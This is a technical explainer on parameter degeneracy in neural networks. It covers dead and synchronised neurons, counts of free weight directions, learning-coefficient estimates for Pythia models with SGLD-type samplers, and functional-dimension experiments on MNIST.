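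The number of neurons that are always off also depends on the dataset. In a fact-probing task in *Sharing Matters* (2024), fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on individual examples remained inactive across all examples. Counting the neurons that are inactive on one prompt would therefore greatly overestimate how many weights are free on the whole task.

### Networks that keep learning new tasks

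A dead neuron's incoming weights are free to vary, but they have no gradient, so training can't use them. This is a practical problem when a network has to learn one task after another. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) tracked each ReLU neuron's firing rate (the fraction of inputs on which it is on) in image classifiers trained on a long series of tasks.

In one experiment, a small convolutional network learned to tell apart two randomly chosen classes of images, then another two, and so on. With standard training, the firing rates of most neurons fell to around zero, and accuracy on new tasks also fell. Combining L2 regularisation (which keeps weights small) with batch normalisation (which rescales activations using statistics from each batch) prevented the extreme firing rates.

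ReDO, a method that resets idle neurons, had mixed results. It largely removed the group with firing rates near zero, but many neurons were on for nearly every input early in the series, and firing rates of 75% to 95% persisted later. In a second experiment, where a network learned more and more of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, most neurons became inactive even with ReDO.

Neurons that are on for every input form a synchronised block, so the early rates near 100% may be a sign of synchronisation. A rate of 95% does not guarantee it, because if two neurons fire independently at that rate, exactly one of them is on for about 10% of inputs.

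In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the data also change during training. Researchers in this field often count dormant neurons. According to Robine and colleagues, a neuron is usually considered dormant if the size of its activation, relative to the others in its layer, is below a threshold. Rescaling can make a neuron dormant without changing the network's outputs or the neuron's firing rate, so the firing rate is a better guide to free weights.

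Robine and colleagues also adjusted neurons' thresholds automatically to keep their firing rates within a target range. This improved the Atari scores of Rainbow DQN, a game-playing system. The improvement suggests firing rates matter in reinforcement learning too, but game scores don't measure how many neurons were dead.

### Synchronised neurons

There is very little direct evidence on synchronised neurons. The contribution statement in Bushnaq and colleagues' 2024 paper credits Cindy Wu with experiments to test neuron synchronisation, but the paper reports no numbers from them. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies look directly at how on-off patterns develop during training. Without a published distribution of block sizes for a trained language model, one can't say how many free directions synchronisation adds.

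*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect few synchronised neurons, apart from those whose incoming weights and biases point in the same direction. The paper studies networks with one hidden layer and one output, trained with weight decay and a little random noise, as the width goes to infinity and the noise to zero. If the distribution of weights converges, the neurons' incoming weights and biases end up along a finite number of directions, and no two of these directions give the same pattern of positive, zero and negative preactivations on the training data.

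Their theorem also implies that at most two of these directions can share an on-off pattern, and only if both boundaries pass exactly through training inputs. Otherwise, neurons with the same on-off pattern are scaled copies, so synchronisation adds no freedom beyond rescaling and linear dependence. The earlier argument about weight decay showed this only for points where the gradient is zero, while the theorem covers the points where noisy training ends up. In an example with 1,000 hidden neurons and two inputs, the weights gather along a small number of directions. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or networks with several outputs, where synchronised neurons needn't be scaled copies.

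Researchers count activation patterns more often than synchronised neurons, but the two counts measure different things. In a table with a row for each neuron, a column for each input, and a 1 wherever the neuron is on, synchronised neurons are identical rows and an activation pattern is a column. Researchers count the different columns to see how finely a network divides its inputs. A layer with B blocks of synchronised neurons can have at most 2^B different columns, so a layer with a million different columns must have at least 20 blocks. A layer of 4,096 neurons could produce that many columns with only 20 blocks of about 200 neurons each.

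Robine and colleagues measure redundancy by the total correlation, which is the sum of the entropies of the individual neurons' on-off states minus the entropy of the whole pattern. For two neurons that are each on half the time, the total correlation is zero if they are independent and one bit if they are synchronised. It is also one bit if each is on exactly when the other is off, so total correlation alone cannot show that neurons are synchronised.

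High redundancy therefore doesn't prove that neurons are synchronised, but low redundancy limits how many can be. When Robine and colleagues brought firing rates closer to a half, total correlation stayed limited, which is mild evidence against widespread synchronisation in those networks. The measure is much less sensitive to neurons that rarely fire. A synchronised pair that is on for 0.1% of inputs adds 0.011 bits, so a hundred such pairs would add about as much as one pair that is on half the time.

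In language models, neurons that respond to the same token are natural candidates for synchronisation. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in OPT-66B that each detect a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "school" and "schools". Two neurons in one layer that detect the same tokens would be nearly synchronised, but the study's criteria allow each to miss 5% of a token's appearances, so the two could disagree on up to a tenth of them. The same study found ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model that fire at regular ranges of positions in the text. These neurons are clearly not synchronised, because their patterns have similar shapes but are shifted relative to each other. Together they cover all positions, and none is redundant.

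Exact synchronisation is more likely to be found at the marker that begins each text. Voita and colleagues mention that, for many neurons, most activations occur at this marker. OPT can't look ahead, so the residual stream there is the same in every text, and any neurons in a layer that fire only at the marker are synchronised. But each of these neurons has only one non-zero value across the dataset, so their activations are proportional, and the count of linear dependences already includes the extra freedom.

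### Correlated firing is a weaker condition

Many neurons tend to fire together. In the sparse model of Cetin and colleagues, an average token activates 29 neurons per layer. If the neurons fired independently, the standard deviation of this number would be at most √29, about 5.4. But the token that activates the most neurons in a layer often activates more than ten times the layer's average, and the first tokens of a text activate far more neurons than later ones. Independent firing can't produce this much variation by chance, so the neurons' firing must be correlated. Neurons that fire together on some tokens may still fire separately on many others.

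Engineers sometimes split a dense MLP into smaller "experts" by grouping neurons that often fire together, so that the model runs only a few experts for each token. These groups are also weak evidence of synchronised neurons, because a clustering algorithm will produce groups whether or not any two neurons have the same firing pattern.

Even near-perfect agreement may not be enough. Take two neurons and 100 inputs. Both have a preactivation of 1 on 49 inputs, and both are off on 50. On the last input, only the first neuron is on. They agree on 99% of inputs, but the cost of mixing their weights depends on the values on the last input. Suppose the first neuron's outgoing weights have length 1 and feed the network's outputs directly. Adding t times the second neuron's incoming weights to the first's, with the usual correction to the outgoing weights, gives:

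| Preactivations on the last input | Agreement | Behavioural loss | Loss at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and −0.01 | 99% | 0.000001t² | 0.000001 |
| 20 and −20 | 99% | 4t² | 4 |

The formulas hold for t between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.0001, a full mixture is well within the noise scale in the first case, but t can be at most 0.005 in the second, so the direction is hardly free there.

Agreement is even less informative for neurons that rarely fire. Two neurons that are each on for 0.5% of tokens, but never for the same token, still agree on 99% of tokens because both are off.

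The correlation between activations would distinguish the two cases in the table, since it is almost exactly 1 in the first and 0.15 in the second. But it can be low even when two neurons are perfectly synchronised. If their activations are (1, 9) on one input, (9, 1) on another and (0, 0) on a third, they have the same firing pattern but a correlation of −0.32. A proper test has to apply the mixture and measure the change in the outputs, or at least weight each disagreement by the preactivations on that input.

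### Attention heads with similar patterns

Bushnaq and colleagues give no measurements for attention heads either. Exact synchronisation should be extremely rare, because two heads have equal attention patterns only if, at each position, their scores before the softmax differ by the same amount for every token they can attend to. Approximate similarity is much more common, since many heads in trained language models put most of their attention on the first token of the text.

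Such heads can look almost identical while passing on different information. Suppose two heads both put 95% of their attention on the first token. The first head puts the remaining 5% on the previous token, and the second puts it on a name earlier in the text. The cosine similarity between the two patterns is 0.997. Now add t times the second head's value matrix to the first's and correct the second head's output matrix as before. The first token's contribution cancels, and the input to the first head's output matrix changes by

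0.05t · (v_previous − v_name),

where v_previous and v_name are the second head's value vectors at those two tokens. If these have length 10 and are perpendicular, a full mixture changes this input by a vector of length 0.71. The name contributes a vector of length only 0.5 to the second head's average. So by this measure the error is larger than everything the second head picks up from the name, despite the similarity of 0.997.

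An attention head that attended only to the first token would resemble a dead neuron. If every text begins with the same marker, the head adds the same vector at every position, and the bias of the attention block can supply that vector instead. In GPT-2 small, all 98,304 weights in the head's value and output matrices could then change without affecting the model's output, as long as the bias changed to compensate. Softmax never puts exactly 100% of the attention on one token, so in practice how freely the weights can change depends on how much attention to the other tokens contributes to the output.

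## Adding up the free directions from all sources

A weight matrix can receive linearly dependent activations and also feed preactivations that have null directions. Some weight changes are then free for both reasons, and adding the two counts would include them twice. Suppose the matrix has d inputs and d′ outputs, the activations have rank r on the dataset, and the Jacobians have pooled rank s. If we use the eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices as coordinates, each weight connects one activation direction to one preactivation direction. With d = 4, d′ = 3, r = 3 and s = 2, one activation direction is unused and one preactivation direction has no effect:

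| | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 | Activation 4 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preactivation 1 | matters | matters | matters | free |
| Preactivation 2 | matters | matters | matters | free |
| Preactivation 3 (no effect) | free | free | free | free twice over |

The unused column has three free weights and the row without effect has four. They share one, so 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 weights are free. In general the overlap has (d − r)(d′ − s) weights, and the total is

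d′(d − r) + d(d′ − s) − (d − r)(d′ − s) = d·d′ − r·s.

The overlap is large when the ranks are low. If a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has r = s = 100, each source frees 900,000 weights. Adding these gives 1.8 million, more than the matrix contains, while the formula gives 990,000. The overlap is smaller if 70% of the neurons are dead, as in some early layers of OPT-66B, and a tenth of the residual directions are unused. In that case, 73% of the first MLP matrix is free, while adding the two fractions gives 80%.

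All these directions are flat to second order, but in a ReLU network, those that come from the Jacobians alone stay flat only until a neuron switches on or off.

When r and s are approximate ranks, the formula misses some nearly free weights. A weight that connects two fairly weak directions can be nearly free even though neither direction is weak enough to lower r or s.

### Products that are dependent when their factors are not

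The formula gives only a lower bound on the number of flat directions. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the product J_i(x) f_j(x), and these products have rank at most r·s over the dataset. If their rank is lower, there are more flat directions than the formula gives.

The formula can miss free directions. For example, with a 2-by-2 matrix W and two inputs, the activations and the Jacobian might both be (1, 0) on the first input and both be (0, 1) on the second. Then r = s = 2, and the formula gives no free directions. But the first input constrains only W₁₁ and the second only W₂₂, so W₁₂ and W₂₁ are free. Each of these weights connects a pair that is never active together, like the pairs of neurons that Grigsby and colleagues describe.

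If the activations and the Jacobian are both non-zero on every input, the rank of the products is at least the larger of r and s. Take a direction u in preactivation space that no Jacobian maps to zero. The component of each gradient along u is a non-zero multiple of f(x), and these multiples span r dimensions, so the rank is at least r. The same argument with the roles of activations and Jacobians swapped shows that it is at least s. The 3-by-4 matrix above therefore has between six and nine flat directions.

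The gap can be much wider than that. In a network with one output, 1,000 inputs give at most 1,000 independent gradients, so a 100-by-100 matrix has at least 9,000 flat directions, even if r = s = 100 and the formula gives zero. More data removes this shortfall, but some joint dependence remains however much data there is. For example, root-mean-square normalisation of the preactivations always leaves the overall scale of W free.

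A common approximation of the Hessian assumes that activations and Jacobians vary independently over the data. Bushnaq and colleagues use it to replace the average of the products with the product of the averages, so one layer's part of the Hessian becomes the Kronecker product of G and K, which contains every entry of G multiplied by every entry of K. K-FAC, which Merullo and colleagues used to rank weight directions, makes the same approximation. The rank of this Kronecker product is exactly r·s, so the approximation treats the lower bound on the number of free directions as the true count.

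In the two-input example (leaving out the factor of 2), the true curvature is 1/2 along W₁₁ and W₂₂ and zero along the other two weights. The approximation gives 1/4 along all four, so both free directions disappear. With exact ranks, the approximation can't add false free directions, because any direction that is flat in the approximation is also flat in that layer's true Hessian.

### Freedom that involves two matrices

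A change to one matrix that has no first-order effect on the outputs is also a flat direction in the Hessian of the whole network. Summing d·d′ − r·s over all the matrices therefore gives a lower bound on the network's number of free directions. The sum leaves out changes to one matrix that compensate for changes to another. The approximation of Bushnaq and colleagues also leaves these out, because it drops all terms between layers.

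The small network with three weights and one ReLU neuron has gradients (9, 3, 5) and (0, 0, 0) on its two inputs, so it has two flat directions. Counting separately gives one flat direction for the two incoming weights and none for the outgoing weight. This count misses the rescaling direction, which changes the incoming and outgoing weights together.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) illustrate such compensation with the loss (u + v)² in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. Each variable counts as one effective parameter when the other is held fixed. Together they still count as only one, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

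Synchronised neurons add compensating directions that depend on the data. A block of n neurons with independent preactivations adds n² of them. If the preactivations are dependent, the counts for the separate matrices already include some of these directions.

Consider three neurons with preactivations x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, on data where x₁ and x₂ are always positive. The neurons are always on, so they form one block. If they feed three outputs and there are no biases, the network has 6 + 9 = 15 weights. On this data it computes a linear map from two numbers to three, which takes six parameters, so nine directions must be free. The contributions depend on the rank of the outgoing matrix:

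| Source of the free directions | Outgoing matrix of rank 3 | Outgoing matrix of rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming matrix alone | 6 − 2·3 = 0 | 6 − 2·2 = 2 |
| Outgoing matrix alone | 9 − 2·3 = 3 | 9 − 2·3 = 3 |
| Mixing, beyond these | 2·3 = 6 | 2·2 = 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

Adding all 3² = 9 mixing directions to the first two rows would give totals of 12 and 14, which are too high. With Bushnaq and colleagues' corrected count, here 2² = 4, the total is right when the outgoing matrix has rank 2 but two too low when it has rank 3.

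### Free directions that interfere with each other

Adding can also overcount free directions. The loss w₁²w₂², familiar from the network y = a·b·x, has two zero Hessian eigenvalues at the origin but an effective parameter count of 1, because each weight is free only while the other stays at zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call such free directions interacting. In their contrasting example, a network with three weights has the loss w₁², so w₂ and w₃ can both vary freely at the same time and the zero set is a plane.

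If the loss is a sum of two parts that depend on separate weights, their learning coefficients add. If it is a product of two such parts, its learning coefficient is the smaller of the two. For example, the model y = w₁·w₂²·x has output loss w₁²w₂⁴, up to a constant, and the two factors have coefficients 1/2 and 1/4. The effective parameter count is twice the smaller coefficient, or 1/2, so the two free directions together count as 1.5.

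Interaction can noticeably reduce the number of free directions when weight decay has driven an unused part of a network to zero. For example, a linear neuron might have 100 incoming weights w and 10 outgoing weights v, all at zero. Its contribution to the loss behaves like ‖w‖²‖v‖². Either set of weights can vary freely while the other stays at zero, so the Hessian has 110 zero eigenvalues. The learning coefficient is the smaller of 100/2 and 10/2, so the effective parameter count is 10, and only 100 of the 110 directions count as free.

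The numbers of free directions in different parts of a network add up if the parts don't affect each other. Bushnaq and colleagues consider two modules with separate inputs and outputs and no connections between them. As long as the connecting weights stay at zero, the behavioural loss is the sum of the two modules' losses, and the total number of free directions is the sum of the numbers in each module. If the first module feeds the second through a few activations, the free directions in the first that also preserve those activations still can't interfere with the second.

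They estimate that a weak connection of weight w removes a number of free directions proportional to 1 − 2 log w / log ε. At ε = 0.0001, a connection of 0.1 removes half as many directions as a connection of 1, and a connection of 0.01 removes none. This estimate assumes that the connections act as independent constraints, and they offer it only as a starting guess. They also argue that modular networks should be more degenerate, all else being equal, but they don't claim that this holds in general because their count leaves out the freedom to change the connecting weights.

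### The total in random networks

One can avoid this bookkeeping by computing the rank for all the weights at once. Grigsby and colleagues did this for untrained ReLU networks with one output. They drew 5,000 random settings for each architecture and computed each network's gradient on a large random sample of inputs. The rank of these gradients estimates the functional dimension. Its highest possible value is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling always frees one direction per hidden neuron. A network of depth 4 with 15 inputs and three hidden layers of width 15 has 735 parameters and 45 hidden neurons, so the maximum is 690, and Grigsby and colleagues used 100 times as many inputs. The share of networks that reached the maximum was:

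| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These shares may be slightly low, because a finite sample of inputs can miss a rare region where some weight matters. They also don't measure how much freedom there is, since a network that falls one direction short counts the same as one that falls hundreds short. The benefit of width seems to depend on widening the input as well. When Grigsby and colleagues kept the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly.

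*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (May 2026) proves that every deep ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two reaches this maximum for at least some weights. This does not contradict the figures for depth 6, because the experiments measured individual random settings, which need not be among those weights.

The proof builds suitable weights one layer at a time. The boundaries of each layer's neurons run almost parallel through a chosen region, and at least one neuron in the layer is on for every input being considered, so no layer hides an earlier boundary. Each boundary of the next layer crosses all of the previous layer's boundaries, and the weights can be reconstructed from how it bends at the crossings. The crossings survive small changes to the weights, so the result holds for a whole neighbourhood of weights. Random weights therefore have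 a nonzero chance of falling in that neighbourhood, but the theorem puts no lower limit on that chance, which could be 1% or 66%.

The earlier theorem of Grigsby and colleagues already covered the architectures in the experiments, and the new theorem also covers architectures with layers narrower than the input. A second new result shows that some networks have free directions beyond rescaling even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function. A total larger than the number of rescaling directions therefore doesn't imply that one can remove a neuron.

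### Learning-coefficient estimates for language models

Unlike the rank, the learning coefficient accounts for interacting directions and a noise scale. Murfet and colleagues argued in 2020 that deep learning needs this quantity, and Lau and colleagues later proposed a local version that researchers can estimate in large networks.

The estimate comes from sampling weight settings near the trained ones with probability proportional to exp(−τL), where L is the increase in loss and τ is a chosen constant, the inverse temperature. If the volume of settings with L below ε grows like ε^λ, the average L over the samples is λ/τ, so multiplying it by τ gives λ. For the loss w², the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2τ), so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value. An extra term keeps the samples close to the trained weights.

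Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the coefficient for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. As a check, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. An informal volume argument predicts that the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

(λ/N) · log₂(1/ε),

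where N is the number of parameters. At a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁶, a network with no free directions (λ = N/2) would need eight bits per weight, and one with half its directions free would need four.

The smallest number of allowed values rose with the estimated coefficient. Over a large range of training, straight lines accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). This is encouraging but not conclusive, because both quantities rise during training and would be somewhat correlated anyway. The fits also use the number of allowed values, while the formula predicts a straight line for its logarithm, the number of bits. A rise of 0.5 nats is large, since it multiplies perplexity by 1.65. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

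Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The samples therefore no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to keep the samples nearby, the pull alone determined the result.

They therefore accepted only draws that left the predictions nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats. They did this separately for each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, on strings of nested brackets. For small moves the average loss matched its quadratic approximation to within 0.04%. In that approximation, a direction whose Hessian eigenvalue is μ adds

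½ · κμ / (1 + κμ)

to the estimate, where κ grows with the inverse temperature and with the distance the draws may cover. A direction with μ far above 1/κ adds about 1/2 and one far below adds almost nothing, so the estimate counts the directions steeper than a cutoff.

The eigenvalues have no gap that would be a natural place for that cutoff. Between κ = 10⁴ and κ = 10⁶, the estimate grew by a factor of about 16, roughly as κ^0.6. The number of directions that matter for these components therefore depends on the scale one chooses.

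Ji and colleagues also found that the joint estimate for the first layer's eight attention heads was 5.8% below the sum of the eight separate estimates. For a quadratic loss, the joint estimate can't exceed the sum, because the heads can compensate for each other as u and v do in (u + v)². The small difference suggests that most of the constraints on these heads don't overlap, at least on bracket strings.

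### How accurate the samplers are

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters, whose exact coefficients are known. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but someone who doesn't already know the coefficient can't tell which step size that is.

The basic sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. At the step sizes where its average estimate was accurate, many of its runs diverged. Two variants that adapt the step size to each weight, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked networks by their true coefficients more accurately, and a correct ranking is often enough to compare networks.

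At the most degenerate optimal weights, SGLD's estimates were too low, and the estimates from all the samplers varied more. At less degenerate optimal weights, SGLD was accurate, but the two adaptive variants gave estimates that were too high. Part of a difference between two networks' estimates can therefore come from the sampler.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum, half the number of parameters, by orders of magnitude. In a small attention-only language model, where the true value is unknown, it gave consistent estimates over training, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. Urdshals and colleagues used the same kind of adaptive sampler.

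No theory explains why these samplers work as well as they do. The known convergence guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and deep linear networks with more than one layer violate that assumption. Good results on those networks don't automatically carry over to language models, as the sampler's behaviour in Pythia-1B shows.

### Equal totals from different sources

Different sources can free the same number of directions, so even an exact total wouldn't be enough to tell which sources are present. In a ReLU network whose layers all have width 100, one linear dependence among activations frees 100 directions, as does one null direction of the Jacobians. Fifty synchronised pairs of neurons also free 100 directions, not counting those from rescaling. If nothing else overlaps or interacts, each of these three cases lowers the learning coefficient by 50.

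The total also includes generic free directions, which exist whatever the model has learned. In GPT-2 small, about 590,000 of these come from inserting an invertible matrix between the value and output matrices of each of the 144 attention heads. Attributing the rest would require measuring r and s for every matrix, finding the synchronised blocks, and comparing the sum with the total. Any difference would come from joint dependence, other changes that compensate across matrices, and interactions, which can partly cancel each other. Urdshals and colleagues report a single coefficient for each model and checkpoint, without a breakdown by source. Ji and colleagues separate the quadratic part of their estimates from the quartic part, but this does not identify the source either, because the activations, the Jacobians or the firing patterns can make a direction flat to second order.

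## Whether free directions stay free on other data

The counts so far apply only to the dataset they were computed on. Adding inputs can only remove free directions, because moving along a free direction must also leave the outputs on the new inputs unchanged. Some directions stop being free after a few inputs are added, while others stay free as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones.

### A small sample frees weights in any network

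Each output on each input adds at most one to the rank of the behavioural Hessian, so with n inputs and k outputs the rank is at most n·k. On 100 inputs, a network with 25,720 parameters and ten outputs has at least 24,720 flat directions even if its weights are random, so one can't infer anything about training from them.

To separate these directions from ones that reflect structure in the data, one can follow the rank as the sample grows. Take a single linear layer with 100 inputs, ten outputs and 1,000 weights. On n inputs in general position, the rank is ten times the number of dimensions they span. Suppose one dataset spans all 100 dimensions and another spans only 60:

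| Inputs in the sample | Bound n·k | Rank, data spanning 100 dimensions | Rank, data spanning 60 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 60 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

With 20 inputs, both datasets leave 800 directions free. With 100 inputs, the first dataset leaves none free and the second still leaves 400, which will stay free no matter how many more inputs of the same kind we add.

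Even after the rank plateaus, rare inputs could still raise it. A pixel with ink in one image in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being blank in every image in a sample of 1,000. If 3,000 further inputs don't raise the rank, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one input in 1,000 would raise it, though such an input could still have a large effect.

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues work out how many inputs it takes to reach R, the highest rank that any inputs can give a network. The smallest sufficient set has between R/k and R inputs, where k is the number of outputs. For R = 25,630 and ten outputs, that means at least 2,563 well-chosen inputs. Randomly drawn inputs also work if their distribution covers the whole input space, but it may take far more of them. If the smallest sufficient set has 2,563 inputs and the network's rarest activation pattern has a probability of 0.001, then by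 their theorem about 5.1 million random inputs are enough to keep the chance of missing the highest rank below 0.1%. Real images don't cover the whole input space, so the rank they give can level off below R.

### The rank in networks trained on digits

The batch functional dimension is the rank of the derivative of the outputs with respect to all the weights, on a fixed set of inputs. It equals the rank of the behavioural Hessian on those inputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that for almost all weights, this rank depends only on the activation patterns (which neurons are on for each input).

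The network's outputs are polynomials in the weights as long as no neuron switches on or off for any input. The rank of the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights is at least r if some r-by-r determinant taken from that matrix is non-zero, and these determinants are polynomials too. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, so almost all weights with the same on/off patterns give the same rank. Apart from exceptional weights, training can therefore change the rank only by switching some neuron on or off for some input.

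They tested this on networks with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of equal width and ten outputs. They trained the networks on 6,000 MNIST images by stochastic gradient descent, then computed the rank on the training images, on 20,000 test images, and on 20,000 or 40,000 vectors of Gaussian noise. The highest possible rank is again the parameter count minus the number of hidden neurons.

The first experiment trained networks of widths 1 to 85 (809 to 82,205 parameters) for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) each. From width 12 upwards, the networks classified every training image correctly. On Gaussian inputs, the rank was nearly always the highest possible. On MNIST images, it was close to the maximum in small networks, but the gap grew with width.

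Up to width 25, the ranks on the 6,000 training images and the 20,000 test images were nearly equal, which suggests a plateau. In wider networks the rank was higher on the test images, so some directions that were free on the training images changed the outputs on the test images. The n·k bound explains part of this gap for the widest networks. With 6,000 images and ten outputs, the rank on the training images can't exceed 60,000, while the highest possible rank at width 85 is 81,950. But the highest possible rank first exceeds 60,000 at width 65, so the bound can't explain the gap in narrower networks.

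A second experiment trained a network of width 30 for 3,000 epochs. The network classified every training image correctly from epoch 120, but its rank on those images kept falling. Its rank on the test images also fell, though more slowly. On Gaussian inputs, the rank fell from its maximum of 25,630 to 24,769, still 96% of the parameter count. This drop could come from a small part of the network, since one first-layer neuron that is off on every Gaussian input would free 814 directions beyond rescaling.

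Bona-Pellissier and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Varying a network's weights gives a set of possible outputs on the training images. If the ideal outputs lie outside this set, the closest achievable outputs lie on its edge, which tends to consist of lower-dimensional pieces. The explanation is plausible, but they illustrate it with a made-up example and don't prove that real training works this way.

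They then made the data harder to fit by adding Gaussian noise to the images. This raised the rank on the training images, which came close to the maximum at the highest noise level. Part of the rise occurs because MNIST's 67 blank pixels leave 67 × 30 = 2,010 weights free at width 30, and noise makes those pixels nonzero, so the weights are no longer free. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that the network learned something more complicated.

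Random labels are a better test because the images stay the same. The researchers replaced up to 4,500 of the 6,000 labels and trained each network until it reproduced them all. At width 30, the test error rose from 8% to 73%, while the rank rose between 0 and 500 random labels and then stayed fairly steady. At widths 50 and 60, the rank increased more clearly, especially on the training images. The higher rank means that networks that memorised more random labels had fewer free directions on the same images, and this difference must come from the weights.

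These ranks depend on a numerical tolerance. By default, the rank functions in NumPy and PyTorch ignore singular values below a threshold that grows with the size of the matrix. For 60,000 rows in single precision, the threshold is about 0.7% of the largest singular value. If the experiments used these settings, some of the directions that appeared during training may be weak rather than exactly free.

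### When a network discards differences between inputs

In 2022, AI safety researchers debated another source of flatness, in networks that discard information. If several inputs produce identical activations at some layer, all later activations are identical too, and so are the gradients with respect to the later weights. The gradients for these inputs can then differ only in their components for the earlier weights. In a network with one output and P earlier weights, they span at most P + 1 dimensions, however many such inputs there are.

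For example, let y = v·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with all three weights equal to 1. The inputs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all give a hidden value of 2. Their gradients with respect to (w₁, w₂, v) are (1, 1, 2), (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). The third gradient is twice the first minus the second, so the three inputs impose only two independent conditions on the weights.

A ReLU makes the effect stronger. In the earlier network b·ReLU(ax + c) + e, only e affects the output when the neuron is off, so a thousand inputs that turn it off together impose only one condition on the parameters. By this argument, a network that discards information early, particularly through ReLUs, should have more free directions.

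A critic objected that most of the mathematics holds for any smooth function, so it shouldn't be expected to explain much about deep learning. Low rank also doesn't guarantee a larger set of weights with the same outputs; the network y = a·b·x at the origin is a counterexample. "Information loss" is nearly another name for low rank, since both mean that something stays constant in some direction.

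Dependent gradients don't prove that a network has discarded information about its inputs. In y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have proportional gradients with respect to the weights, but their outputs differ whenever w₁ + w₂ isn't zero.

The person who proposed the argument later agreed that the written mathematics was standard, and no longer believes that the argument's exact form is relevant to practical networks. An approximate form, with a small determinant in place of a low rank, might still hold, but they doubt it would be very useful. In early experiments on networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of free directions was also a poor predictor of which solution training would find.

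A direction can also be approximately free. For example, if two gradients have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.99, their matrix of inner products has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. Changing the weights along the difference between the two gradients then has only a small effect on either output. Whether this direction counts as free depends on the noise scale, as it does for weak activation directions.

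### Inputs that leave the training subspace

Suppose the activations f(x) have no component along the direction u on the training data, so Wu is free. If a new input has u·f(x) = s, the next layer receives an extra s·Wu. The network's output on that input then depends on weights that the training data left undetermined.

With plain gradient descent, those weights still have their starting values, because the gradient for W is an average of terms g(x)f(x)ᵀ, each of which gives zero when multiplied by u. He, Tsai and Ward (2022) work this out for linear regression in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*. If one input coordinate is zero throughout training, its weight keeps its random initial value, and that value determines how much the trained model's output changes when the coordinate changes.

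Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate how large the reaction is in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They assume that training changes only the first layer, whose initial weights have variance 1/d for d inputs. If the data leave ℓ dimensions unused and half the neurons are on, then with high probability the output's gradient in the unused dimensions has a length of at least

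√(ℓ / 4d).

For MNIST's 67 blank pixels, this bound is √(67/3,136) ≈ 0.15. It holds with a probability of at least 98%, regardless of how long training continues or how well the network fits its data.

They also prove that a small change in the unused dimensions can flip the predicted class, and that the same direction works for every input with a given predicted class. But the theorem requires many unused dimensions, more than 65,000 with 100 neurons and 100,000 inputs.

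Real data rarely have that many exactly unused dimensions. Melamed and colleagues point out that 153 principal components account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 account for the same share in CIFAR-10. The data still vary slightly along most of the remaining directions, so gradient descent does change the weights along them.

He and colleagues show that this can make matters worse. Suppose the labels depend only on one coordinate, and a second coordinate contains pure noise of size σ. The best weight for the noise would be zero, but in a sample of N examples the noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance. The weight that fits the sample best is therefore of order

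1 / (σ√N).

With σ = 0.01 and 100 examples, the weight is about 10, so a new input whose second coordinate is 1 could change the output by about 10. Reducing the weight to about 1 takes around 10,000 examples. Gradient descent also approaches this solution slowly, in a time proportional to 1/σ². At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes about 100,000 steps, and until then the weight stays fairly close to its initial value.

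### What weight decay does to free weights

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay makes a network stop responding to unused directions. The sum of squared weights is the same in any rotated set of axes, so a penalty on it also shrinks the column Wu for an unused direction u. No gradient from the data opposes this, so the column should go to zero, and the network will then ignore u in new inputs. Melamed and colleagues similarly find that, in their setting, a sufficiently strong penalty makes the network more robust to changes off the data subspace, as does starting from smaller weights.

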